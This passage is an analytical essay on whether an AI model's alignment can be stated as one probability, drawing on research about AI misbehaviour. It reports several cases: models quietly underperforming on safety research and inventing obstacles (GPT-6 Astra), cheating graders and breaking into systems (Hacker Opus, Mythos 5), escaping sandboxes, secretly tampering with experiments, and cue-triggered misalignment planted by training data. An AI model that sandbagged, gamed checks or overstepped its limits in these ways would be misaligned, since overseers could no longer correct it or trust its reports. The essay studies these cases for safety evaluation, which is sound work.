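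Something other than a shared trait may also explain the factor. It correlated at 0.72 with a measure of general capability in the 19 models that had been scored on it, so capability could account for about half of the variation (0.72² is 0.52). Petrova and Burden add that developers may apply similar training to many behaviours at once. A company that works hard on honesty probably works hard on privacy too, and its models would then do well on both even if nothing inside them connected the two. The sample also had fewer models than behaviours, so the pattern could change in a larger one.

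### Ranking models and predicting one model

Even a perfect factor would leave open whether any one model is consistent. Here are three invented models:

| | Honesty | Resisting attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 3 |
| Model B | 4 | 2 |
| Model C | 3 | 1 |

One score per model explains all the variation between models in this table, because the model that is best at honesty is also best at resisting attacks, by the same margin. But every model is two points worse at resisting attacks than at honesty, so a customer who saw A's honesty score and expected the same performance under attack would be badly wrong. Factor analysis can't detect this gap because the rescaling gives every behaviour the same average, which removes any weakness that all the models share.

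Robustness, which covers attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, was the lowest-scoring category for 14 of the 24 models, including the top three. Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 4.88 on safety but only 4.03 on robustness.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also reports a difference between behavior in tests and in production. Models that scored better on one of OpenAI's tests tended to do better in production. But models that often reasoned about how someone might be evaluating them respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. The test was useful for comparing models, even though its rates didn't match those in production.

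That is enough for a customer choosing between M and a rival. But if the person who said "95%" meant that M would fail in at most 1% of its real tasks, they need the failure rate itself to carry over from the tests to the office.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments that alter one model give more direct evidence of what happens inside it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, models trained this way answered 47.4% of the questions correctly, fewer than the original model did. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

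This is stronger evidence for unity than the general factor, because the researchers changed one behaviour and others changed too, so something inside the model must connect them. One explanation is that the training altered the character, or "persona", that the model plays in every conversation. Training on harmless behaviour can have a similar effect. Astral Codex Ten describes a follow-up in which researchers taught a model the 19th-century names of birds, and it began to express 19th-century views about women.

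Some people in AI safety found these results encouraging. If the effects of a little bad training can spread so far, the effects of a little good training might too, and developers wouldn't have to train a model for every situation separately.

Even in the original work, though, the bad behavior spread unevenly. Betley and colleagues noticed that the model trained on insecure code behaved worse when they asked their questions in a coding context.

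### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues followed up on that unevenness by testing several proposed remedies for emergent misalignment. The remedies worked on the usual questions. The researchers then added small reminders of the bad training data to those questions.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. None of its answers were misaligned when the user asked how to make money quickly, but 4.3% were when the user asked how to do it in the maritime industry.

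Another experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was an instruction to fill in a template and write the answer as Python text, even though the questions weren't about programming.

| Share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers with the cue, GPT-4o | Misaligned answers with the cue, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

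Without the cue, the rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 at every mixture up to 90% insecure code. Someone who asked only questions without the cue would have thought that GPT-4o's misalignment was almost gone.

Training on helpful data after the harmful data reduced misaligned answers more. GPT-4o trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time when the cue was present. That rate was still higher than without the cue, but a customer might well accept it.

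Some cues would be very hard to guess. A remedy called inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, so that the model has less reason to change its character. Dubiński and colleagues used such an instruction to train ten copies of GPT-4.1, differing only in their random seeds, on data that otherwise leads the model to adopt the persona of Hitler. Nine of the copies almost never claimed to be Hitler when they had no special instructions. After the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of those nine still never did, but others did up to 90% of the time.

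These small experiments used models that researchers deliberately damaged, so they show that such pockets can exist but not how common they are. The setup is realistic in one respect, though, because bad examples that slip into a developer's training data will also be mixed with much more good data, which is the condition that hid the problem here.

Larger experiments at Anthropic have also produced models that are misaligned in some situations but not others. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then sabotaged safety work. Further training made it behave well in chat, but it remained misaligned when programming.

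Hacker Opus, the version of Claude that would help with a terrorist plot only when it could see a grader, is a more extreme case. In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained it on 80 sets of tasks that they knew a model could cheat on. In a simulated security test, it attacked another organisation's systems to steal the answers, even after describing those systems as real. The model it started from never did this. When there was no clear grader, Hacker Opus appeared aligned, and the researchers found no sign of self-preservation or sabotage of research.

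Hacker Opus looks very inconsistent when its tasks are sorted by topic, but very consistent when they are sorted by whether there is a grader to satisfy. A defender of the binary reading can therefore say that one fact about the model, that it seeks reward from graders, predicts both its bad behavior and its good behavior. I find that convincing for Hacker Opus. But the researchers knew how they had trained it, and a customer using M for the first time wouldn't know which way of sorting the tasks to try.

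Astral Codex Ten relays a theory from the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist about which behaviours spread. It holds that "reflexes", such as a clickbait writing style, carry over from training to everything else because the model produces them without thinking about consequences. Elaborate plans, such as hacking a website to pass a benchmark, stay in the situations where they are useful. If that is right, M's small faults would be much better evidence about its other small faults than about whether it would ever plan something serious. The theory rests mainly on one person's everyday use of two models.

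### The same work under two descriptions

In November 2026, OpenAI reported a gap of this kind in GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not intentionally damaged. Researchers had noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles during safety research. One project, on how models sabotage work, made no progress for days until the team switched to another model.

OpenAI then built pairs of programming tasks. The two versions of each task had the same technical content, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Only the names in the code, the comments and the documentation differed, which made one version look like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Graders scored Astra against a list of items it couldn't see. Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities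 version. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

OpenAI tried to find the source of the difference by removing more and more runs from the comparison:

| Runs left in the comparison | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| No open refusals | 5 |
| Also no stated decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also no expression of ethical doubt, however brief | 0.75 |

The big drop is in the last row. Astra seems to do less when it has ethical doubts, even when it never writes down a decision to hold back. This doesn't prove that the doubts cause the drop, because the runs without doubts may differ in other ways. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half.

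People disagree about how bad it is that Astra covertly underperforms on safety research. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, considers silent sabotage of safety research perhaps the most fundamentally misaligned thing a model could do. He quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, as thinking the model is just uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to get around safeguards. The researcher Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research, though it couldn't rule out motives that Astra never wrote down.

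Astra's behavior clearly depends on how someone describes the work, but the results in both settings could come from a single tendency to do less, without admitting it, on tasks it considers ethically doubtful. In OpenAI's own everyday use, Astra expressed such doubts in 7.9% of its reasoning on safety tasks and 2.9% on capabilities tasks. It explicitly decided to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests.

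So the Astra result is evidence against a single failure rate for all work, and weaker evidence against a single underlying disposition. It also shows that consistency can disappear between versions. A customer who had checked that Sol behaved the same way on both kinds of work would have been wrong to assume the same of Astra, whose gap grew from close to zero at the start of reinforcement learning to six points by the end.

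### Different results in the same situation

Models can also behave differently when nothing important about the situation changes. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models into simulated jobs where an AI auditor played the other people. In one job, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing his company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. It sent eleven investors a figure that the company's lawyer hadn't approved, and later deleted the payment from a spreadsheet. When the founder also asked it to rewrite the board minutes, it refused.

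In another run of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 refused to send the investors the figure. In a third, it sent the figure, found stronger evidence of fraud, and warned the investors while the founder was away. Anyone who saw only one of these runs would form a firm opinion of GPT-5.5 that depended on which run they saw.

A second scenario gives some idea of how much models differ. Each of twelve models worked at a simulated AI laboratory on an experiment it had earlier objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly tampered with the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs and interfered openly in eight more. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once. The other ten models never acted covertly in 200 runs, although most of them sometimes interfered openly.

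Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these numbers because they developed the scenario by trying it on particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. The numbers are also imprecise with only 20 runs. By the formula used for the paper's error bars, 11 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 74%.

A single alignment number could still describe a model that varies in this way. GPT-5.5 could have a fixed chance of refusing to help the founder, and a similar chance of refusing in other cases of fraud. We can't determine whether it does from three runs of one scenario.

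Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error comes from this sort of scatter. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much individual results scatter around that average. The model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and close to 1 if almost all of its error is scatter.

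Suppose two models each do ten tasks many times, and we count a failure as 1 and a success as 0. Model A always fails one task and never the others. Model B fails each task 10% of the time. On each task, B's average result is 0.1 from perfect, so its bias² is 0.01 and its variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

| | Failure rate | Total bias² | Total variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
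| Model B | 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions, even when comparing attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models made more systematic errors on easy questions and more scattered ones on the hardest questions, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers expect advanced models' failures on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

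If they are right, counting failures may describe models better than searching for hidden goals does. But "coherent" in their sense is nearly the opposite of consistent across situations. Model A behaves completely differently on one task, yet its error-incoherence is 0. Model B's is 0.9, even though a single failure rate describes it perfectly.

Inconsistent errors don't rule out a plan either. A schemer that sabotages a job at random one time in a hundred would have an error-incoherence of 0.99 on that job. Hägele and colleagues also measured bias only on tasks with known right answers, and they leave the search for hidden goals to other methods.

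### Whether good training spreads

If a model had one alignment, then improving its behavior in one situation should improve it in others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried this with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs on three tests that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
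|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | About 3% |
| The same, with almost three times as much data | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | About 1% |

The last two rows have the same result, but the advice data was about 28 times smaller and much less like the tests. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The model trained on this data also did best on a separate, broader audit of misaligned behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test results without reducing misbehaviour on held-out audits.

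Anthropic had already seen this in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After training on artificial dilemmas, the model almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model then treated the scenario as a story about some other AI and fell back on what it had learned from science fiction. Earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, which left a gap when models began to use tools.

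In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly. This mostly fits the results in *Teaching Claude Why*, since the direct training there generalized poorly and "often" allows the advice data to be an exception. I would trust the team's statement more as a description of what usually happens, because the successes come from older models and a few related tests. Kutasov and colleagues add that how far training generalizes depends on the method. If so, nobody can say in general whether models have one alignment, and a developer who wants to claim it for M has to show that M's training produced it.

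### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have had a similar argument about human character. In 1968, Walter Mischel pointed out that people's behavior in one situation is usually a weak guide to their behavior in another, with correlations seldom above about 0.3. A child who cheats on a spelling test might play fair in games. Mischel's critics replied that people do differ in character, but that single acts are too noisy to reveal it.

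In 2001, William Fleeson proposed reconciling both points by treating a trait as a distribution of behaviour. Fleeson asked people to report several times a day, for a few weeks, how they were acting. Each person's behaviour varied a great deal from hour to hour, and even quiet people were sometimes talkative. But a person's average in one week was close to their average in another.

The scores in Petrova and Burden's data average many scenarios, which removes noise that would weaken the correlation between single acts. Their average correlation of 0.54 therefore doesn't show that models are more consistent than people.

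Fleeson's idea fits the graded reading well. "M is honest" could mean that a steady share of M's reports are honest, which would explain how GPT-5.5 could help with a fraud in one run and refuse in the next. But that share stays steady only while the mix of situations does, as with M's honesty about printed and handwritten invoices. For most people the mix changes little from one week to the next, whereas a company can move M from invoices to safety research overnight.

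Mischel's later work may describe Astra better. Mischel came to think that people do have stable patterns, of the form "if this happens, they do that". A boy might reliably be aggressive when adults warn him and friendly when other children approach him. "If the task seems ethically doubtful, Astra quietly does less" and "if there is a grader, Hacker Opus cheats" have the same form. Someone who knows such a pattern can predict what the model will do, but can't express the pattern as a single number.

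### What would settle it

One experiment could do much to settle whether M behaves consistently enough to have one alignment. People who had no part in training M would choose 40 kinds of work, including odd formats, unusual names and different descriptions of the same task. They would run M 500 times on each kind, use the results from 20 kinds to predict M's failure rate on the other 20, and compare the prediction with the actual rate.

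Suppose M fails 1% of the time on the first 20 kinds. If its failure rate is the same everywhere, chance alone would spread the measured rates on the other 20 between roughly 0.2% and 2%. Results in that range would support a single number for M, at least for work resembling the 40 kinds. Suppose instead that M fails 1% of the time on 19 of the other 20 and 22% on the last, about the rate that Dubiński and colleagues found in GPT-4o with a coding cue. The average over those 20 kinds would still be about 2%, but no single rate would describe M. The context-relative reading would then be accurate, unless someone found a simple pattern behind the exception.

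That experiment tests whether M has one failure rate. To find out whether M's misbehaviour has one source, as the binary reading suggests, researchers would have to change the suspected source and see whether M's behaviour changed in every situation. OpenAI has tried something like this with Astra. It suspected one set of training data, so it subtracted the weight changes caused by that data from the finished model. The gap between safety and capabilities work then disappeared. Other experiments didn't show that the data was enough to explain the behaviour, so OpenAI still doesn't know the cause.

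If a change like that also stopped M from hiding skipped checks, flattering users, and misbehaving under odd cues, we would have good reason to think that "aligned" describes a single property of M. But if each fault needed a separate fix, it would be better to give each one its own probability.

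## Which situations and which models the probability is taken over

Even a single fault, such as reporting a skipped check as done, has no probability until someone decides which cases to count. To estimate how likely M is to do this tomorrow, a person could use M's rate in tests, M's rate on real invoices, or the rate for the developer's earlier models. These rates will probably differ, and tomorrow's task has something in common with all three sets of cases. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, where a reference class is the set of cases over which someone takes a frequency or probability.

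### One case, many frequencies

The logician John Venn described the difficulty in 1866. Everyone has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. An insurer who wants to know whether a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis will live another ten years could use the death rate for Englishmen, for 50-year-olds or for people with tuberculosis. In the 20th century, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

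In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) discuss a puzzle where this advice doesn't help. Only 10 of the 1,000 people at a rodeo paid to get in. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The probability that he sneaked in is 99% if we treat him as one of the crowd, 33% as a Canadian, and 10% as a scout. The narrowest class, Canadian scouts, contains only Alfred, so it has no data.

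(These particular numbers actually give Alfred away. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so someone who paid must be both a scout and a Canadian. If eleven people had paid, the puzzle would return.)

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of this problem affect the other main accounts of probability as well as the one that defines it as frequency. If a chance is the tendency of a physical set-up, we have to specify what the set-up includes. For M, it might be the weights and the task, or it might also include the customer's instructions and everything M has done so far that day. A probability based on counting equally possible cases depends on how we divide up the possibilities, and one that measures how strongly evidence supports a claim depends on how we describe the evidence.

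If a credence only has to be consistent with a person's other credences, it needs no reference class, but then it is unclear why anyone should act on it. If it also has to fit known frequencies, the person needs to know which frequencies to use.

Hájek's partial solution is to treat conditional probability as basic. Alfred has one probability of having sneaked in given that he is a scout and another given that he is Canadian, and the two don't conflict. Similarly, "M is 95% likely to be aligned" is incomplete until we specify what the probability is conditional on. Hájek concedes that a practical problem remains, because a guard deciding whether to question Alfred still has to act on one of the numbers.

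An alignment probability requires a class of situations and a class of models. The speaker can choose the situations by stating which ones the claim covers, such as this customer's 10,000 tasks. The speaker can't choose the models as freely, because they supply the evidence about M, and comparing M only with safe models doesn't make it safer.

### Which models to compare M with

Suppose 200 language models have been in use long enough for people to know whether they regularly hide that they skipped work, and 30 of them do. M's developer made ten of the 200, and one of those does. Four others went through the same new kind of training as M, and two of those do. Before anyone tests M, the probability that it regularly hides skipped work could be 15%, 10% or 50%, depending on which group of models it is taken over. None of the 200 shares both M's developer and M's training, so M is in the same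 position as Alfred.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued from an explicitly described class of models, those it would train in the near future under its current standard practices. It claimed that any such model was relatively unlikely to have dangerous coherent misaligned goals. Part of its evidence was that people had used Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models so widely, including for fairly high-stakes work, that such goals would probably have produced warning signs, and Anthropic had seen none. Anthropic also estimated that the equivalent of dozens of full-time researchers were studying its released models in ways that might reveal serious misalignment. Because Opus 4.6 resembled Opus 4.5 in training and abilities, Anthropic considered it very unlikely to have such goals.

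Anthropic also explained that this argument requires experience with an earlier model that had similar training, was not dramatically less capable, and showed no significant warning signs despite an active search. The argument therefore can't show in advance that all future Claude models will be safe. Someone could also tamper with the training data, which might change a model's alignment even if the developer's methods and the model's abilities stayed the same.

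A patient schemer would leave the same clean record, though Anthropic thought a current model was very unlikely to become one without earlier failures that gave some sign of the danger. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about how misalignment develops.

Outsiders also struggle to judge how similar two models are. Anthropic called the differences between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 moderate, but withheld part of that passage from the public version to protect its intellectual property.

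Narrow classes of models are also very small. The February report lists 19 Claude models. Suppose that none of them had a dangerous coherent goal, although nobody knows this for certain. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating a probability from a short record, gives the next model a probability of

(number of models with such a goal + 1) / (number of models + 2) = 1/21

or about 5%. If only the two newest models on the list are similar enough to count, the answer is 1/4, or 25%. The estimate rises because two clean cases are much weaker evidence than 19. The rule treats the models as if they were separate draws about which we know nothing else, so neither number is a serious estimate for a real Claude model. But the same trade-off affects better methods.

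### When a new model leaves the class

A seemingly small change in training can make a model quite different from its predecessors. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, according to its September 2026 assessment of its cybersecurity incidents. It trained only the first on tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries, including impossible tasks where the right response was to accept failure. The second did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs, and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic chose it and now thinks that omitting the tasks was a mistake.

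Anthropic later put several models through simulated security exercises that they couldn't solve within the rules. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of its runs. Four earlier models, from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, did so in between 21% and 39% of theirs, so a prediction for Mythos 5 based on those rates would have been far too low. The rate for its successor, Mythos 5.1, was 33%, within the earlier models' range.

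Mythos 5 might still be comparable to its predecessors in other respects. Anthropic found no evidence in the real incidents that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task. The February argument was about coherent misaligned goals, so Mythos 5's recklessness doesn't refute it. Someone comparing M with earlier models therefore has to judge their similarity separately for each kind of misbehaviour.

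A clean record also depends on where people have looked. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a security test, and Anthropic didn't find out until August. Anthropic considers this incident no more severe than the others, and knowing about it wouldn't have overturned the February conclusion about goals. But Anthropic's record of its models' behaviour was missing a serious incident when it published that conclusion.

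### What M spends its time doing

Software engineers choose situations by describing how people use a program. In the early 1990s, John Musa, a reliability engineer at Bell Labs, popularised the "operational profile", a list of the things users do with a program and how likely each one is. For a cash machine, the profile might be 80% withdrawals, 15% balance checks and 5% deposits. Engineers can then test the program on that mix. A fault in the deposit function matters much less if hardly anyone makes deposits.

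If p(k) is the share of M's tasks that are of kind k, and f(k) is M's failure rate on that kind, then

overall failure rate = the sum over all kinds k of p(k) × f(k)

Suppose M fails 0.1% of ordinary tasks and 5% of long unsupervised ones.

| Share of tasks that are unsupervised | Calculation | Overall failure rate | Expected failures in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% | About 0.15% | About 15 |
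| 20% | 0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 5% | About 1.1% | About 108 |

M is the same model in both rows. If "aligned" means failing no more than 1% of the time, M no longer counts as aligned once unsupervised work passes about 18% of the total.

The mix of tasks can also reverse a comparison between models. A rival might fail 0.2% of ordinary tasks and 8% of unsupervised ones, which is worse than M on both. But if only 1% of its work is unsupervised, its overall failure rate is about 0.28%. A buyer who compared this with M's 1.1% would conclude that the rival was about four times as reliable. To avoid this, the buyer needs to know the failure rate for each kind of work, or at least the mix behind each total.

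The shares also depend on whether we count tasks or hours. If 1% of M's tasks are unsupervised and each takes eight hours, while an ordinary task takes six minutes, the unsupervised tasks take up about 45% of M's working time. Someone estimating the chance of an incident tonight might care more about the hours than the number of tasks.

Good results can also make an operational profile outdated, because they encourage people to trust a model with more. A customer who hears that M fails only 0.15% of the time may start giving it more long jobs to do alone, which raises the failure rate.

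### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to get the mix of situations from actual use. In December 2025, it described evaluations built from real users' conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents results from a newer version of the method.

Researchers randomly select user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying information, and delete everything after each message. An unreleased model then writes the next reply. An AI grader measures how often these replies contain each kind of misbehaviour, and that rate becomes the forecast for the released model. After the release, researchers apply the same grader to real conversations to check the forecast.

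OpenAI tried this on several GPT-5 models with 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour, such as lying about tools. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For example, if the true rate was 10 in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Replaying conversations correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in seven.

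A much simpler forecast uses the previous model as the reference class and assumes the new model will misbehave just as often. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations beat this forecast on 11 of the 20 behaviours but was no more accurate overall. It did better on behaviours whose rates changed a lot, beating the simpler forecast on eight of those 11. Forecasts are most useful for these behaviours, although nobody can be sure beforehand which ones they will be.

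The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a much better forecast.

When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release, many of the largest errors remained, so choosing the wrong conversations wasn't the main cause. They mostly blame differences between the simulation and the real product, and estimate that without these the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Two tasks that start with the same words can therefore belong in different classes, because the systems around the model behave differently.

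The forecasts also cover only part of what people do with the models. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats, access through the programming interface, and conversations with attached files. A company that sends M invoices as attachments would fall outside the class for at least two reasons. (They tested a version for coding agents separately, using another AI model to imitate the tools.)

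Even the remaining conversations changed over time. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, though updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying the most recent conversations available. That won't solve the problem if a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, because the old conversations won't contain requests for it.

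Replayed conversations seem much harder to recognise as tests than traditional tests are. When asked to tell tests from real conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of traditional tests. A model could therefore easily treat traditional tests as a separate category.

Outside researchers can't normally see private conversations, so OpenAI tested whether they could use WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with older versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of about 2.4, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. That is surprisingly good for such old conversations, but OpenAI checked it only against ordinary chat. With either source, OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000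 messages.

### A test that reached real systems

It isn't obvious whether the break-ins that Anthropic assessed in September count as tests or as real use. Claude had instructions to attack a target, with the usual safeguards switched off, but the systems it broke into were real. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, whereas Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company and assumed the company was part of the exercise.

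The four incidents involved seven runs. Here are some of the frequencies that someone could calculate from Anthropic's numbers:

| Cases counted | Harmful runs | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| About 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet | 6, from the three incidents Anthropic found first | About 1 in 24,000 |
| About 481 million transcripts in a much wider search | 7 | About 1 in 69 million |
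| 150 simulated runs of Mythos 5 on impossible security exercises | About 123 | 82% |

The lowest frequency is reassuring only if the 481 million transcripts offered similar opportunities to do harm, but many of them came from unrelated training and tests. The highest frequency probably overstates the danger, because an AI auditor was trying to bring out bad behaviour. The transcript counts also combine several models, while the 82% is for Mythos 5 alone.

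Anthropic considers the misbehaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. If cyberattack exercises are the right class of situations, most customers have little to worry about. But Anthropic also tested its models on simulated software and data work that they couldn't finish without getting past the limits of a sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get past them in 59% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 never did. For Mythos 5, at least, "tasks that are impossible within the rules" seems to be a more useful class than "cyberattacks".

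Anthropic doesn't know how often the conditions that led to harm in its simulated security exercises arise in real use. How often a situation arises also matters for office work. If one task in 10,000 were impossible within the rules and Mythos 5 broke out in 59% of those, it would do so in about 0.006% of all tasks. If one task in 100 were like this, the figure would be about 0.6%. Anthropic's simulations estimate the failure rate for one kind of task, but a customer also needs to know how common that kind is.

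Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality. An operational profile can have the same kind of gap, and leaving a kind of task off its list in effect gives that task a probability of zero.

We could instead sort the cases by what the model believed. In the simulated security exercises, every time Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, it had described either the whole environment or the people in it as fake. Cases where Mythos 5 describes the situation as fake therefore look like a class with a high failure rate.

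What Mythos 5 said was partly a result of the fault Anthropic was investigating. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the real incident on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly drew that conclusion in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. A customer can't use a class of tasks defined by what the model says to predict failures, because whether a task falls into the class depends on how badly the model reasons once it has started.

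### Ways of choosing a class

Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable data works well for common, repetitive work. If M has processed 50,000 handwritten invoices for a customer, its record on those is probably a better guide to the next one than its record on all tasks. But someone has to decide how much data is enough. The advice also doesn't determine which class to use when a task belongs to two narrow classes and neither contains the other. This could happen with an unsupervised job on handwritten invoices if M has done many unsupervised jobs and processed many handwritten invoices, but never both together.

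Another approach is to group cases by the features that affect the outcome. The philosopher Wesley Salmon wanted classes to be homogeneous, meaning that no further relevant feature would divide them into groups with different frequencies. *The propensity theory* (2007) also uses causes to address the problem, combining a causal account of probability with decision theory. On this approach, an invoice's arrival on a Tuesday would matter only if it changed how M behaved.

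Anthropic's experiments show how researchers can look for such features. Anthropic took transcripts of the incidents, changed the evidence, and reran the model from that point. With the original evidence, Opus 4.7 engaged with the real company's system in about 69% of reruns. Adding evidence that the company was a long-established business hardly changed the rate. A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to about 23%, and a more forceful note from the user reduced it to zero.

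The results for Mythos 5 were different. When it had stronger evidence that the systems were real, it said so about 88% of the time just before committing to its harmful plan, up from about 11%. But it went ahead with the plan about 45% of the time either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped it from following its original plan, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So the features that matter for one model may not matter for the next, and researchers can't find them all in advance. If they did include every relevant detail, the class might be as small as Alfred's.

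A third option is to let the decision determine the class. A customer considering M for invoices should care about the invoices M would receive. The developer, deciding whether to release M, should care about everything all its users would do with it. They can reasonably give different probabilities because they are asking about different events.

The customer's tasks haven't happened yet, so the customer still has to estimate M's failure rate on them from other cases. The customer's decision can also change the class of cases the probability is taken over, for example when a good result persuades the customer to supervise M less. The customer should then estimate a separate rate for each option, and can compare these rates without deciding which is M's true failure rate.

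Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem becomes easier when people make many predictions. Suppose one forecaster predicts M's failures from the format of the invoice, and another predicts them from whether anyone is supervising. Both might get M's overall failure rate right. But on printed invoices with no supervision, the first might predict a failure rate of 0.1%, and the second 5%. In 1,000 such tasks, the first expects one failure and the second expects 50. If M fails 47, the first forecaster is clearly wrong about these tasks and can correct the forecast. If they repeat this wherever they disagree, their predictions should become similar for most tasks.

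That can work for M's tasks because there are thousands of them. It doesn't help much in deciding which models M resembles, because there is only one M and few models are like it. The developer could train more copies with different random seeds and see how many hide skipped work. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 this way, and the copies didn't all behave alike, so the result could be informative. But they gave an existing model a small amount of extra training. Repeating M's full training even ten times would probably cost far more than a developer would pay for one estimate.

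## What passing behavioural tests shows under each reading

M's 1,000 clean tests are nearly all the evidence anyone has about it. Under Bayes' rule, their effect on a person's credence that M is aligned depends on how likely a clean record is if M is aligned and how likely it is if M isn't. The first probability is 1 if we assume an aligned model never fails, but the second is much harder to estimate.

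### A misaligned model with a known failure rate

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a hypothetical coding assistant whose numbers match M's. Before testing, a company thinks the assistant is 50% likely to be misaligned. It runs 1,000 tests, releases the assistant only if it never misbehaves in them, and then uses it 10,000 times.

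The simplest assumption is that a misaligned model misbehaves at random in 1% of tasks. For M, the calculation goes like this:

- Before the tests, the odds of misalignment are 1 to 1.
- A misaligned M would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004.
- After the tests, the odds of misalignment are about 0.00004 to 1, which is below 1 in 20,000.

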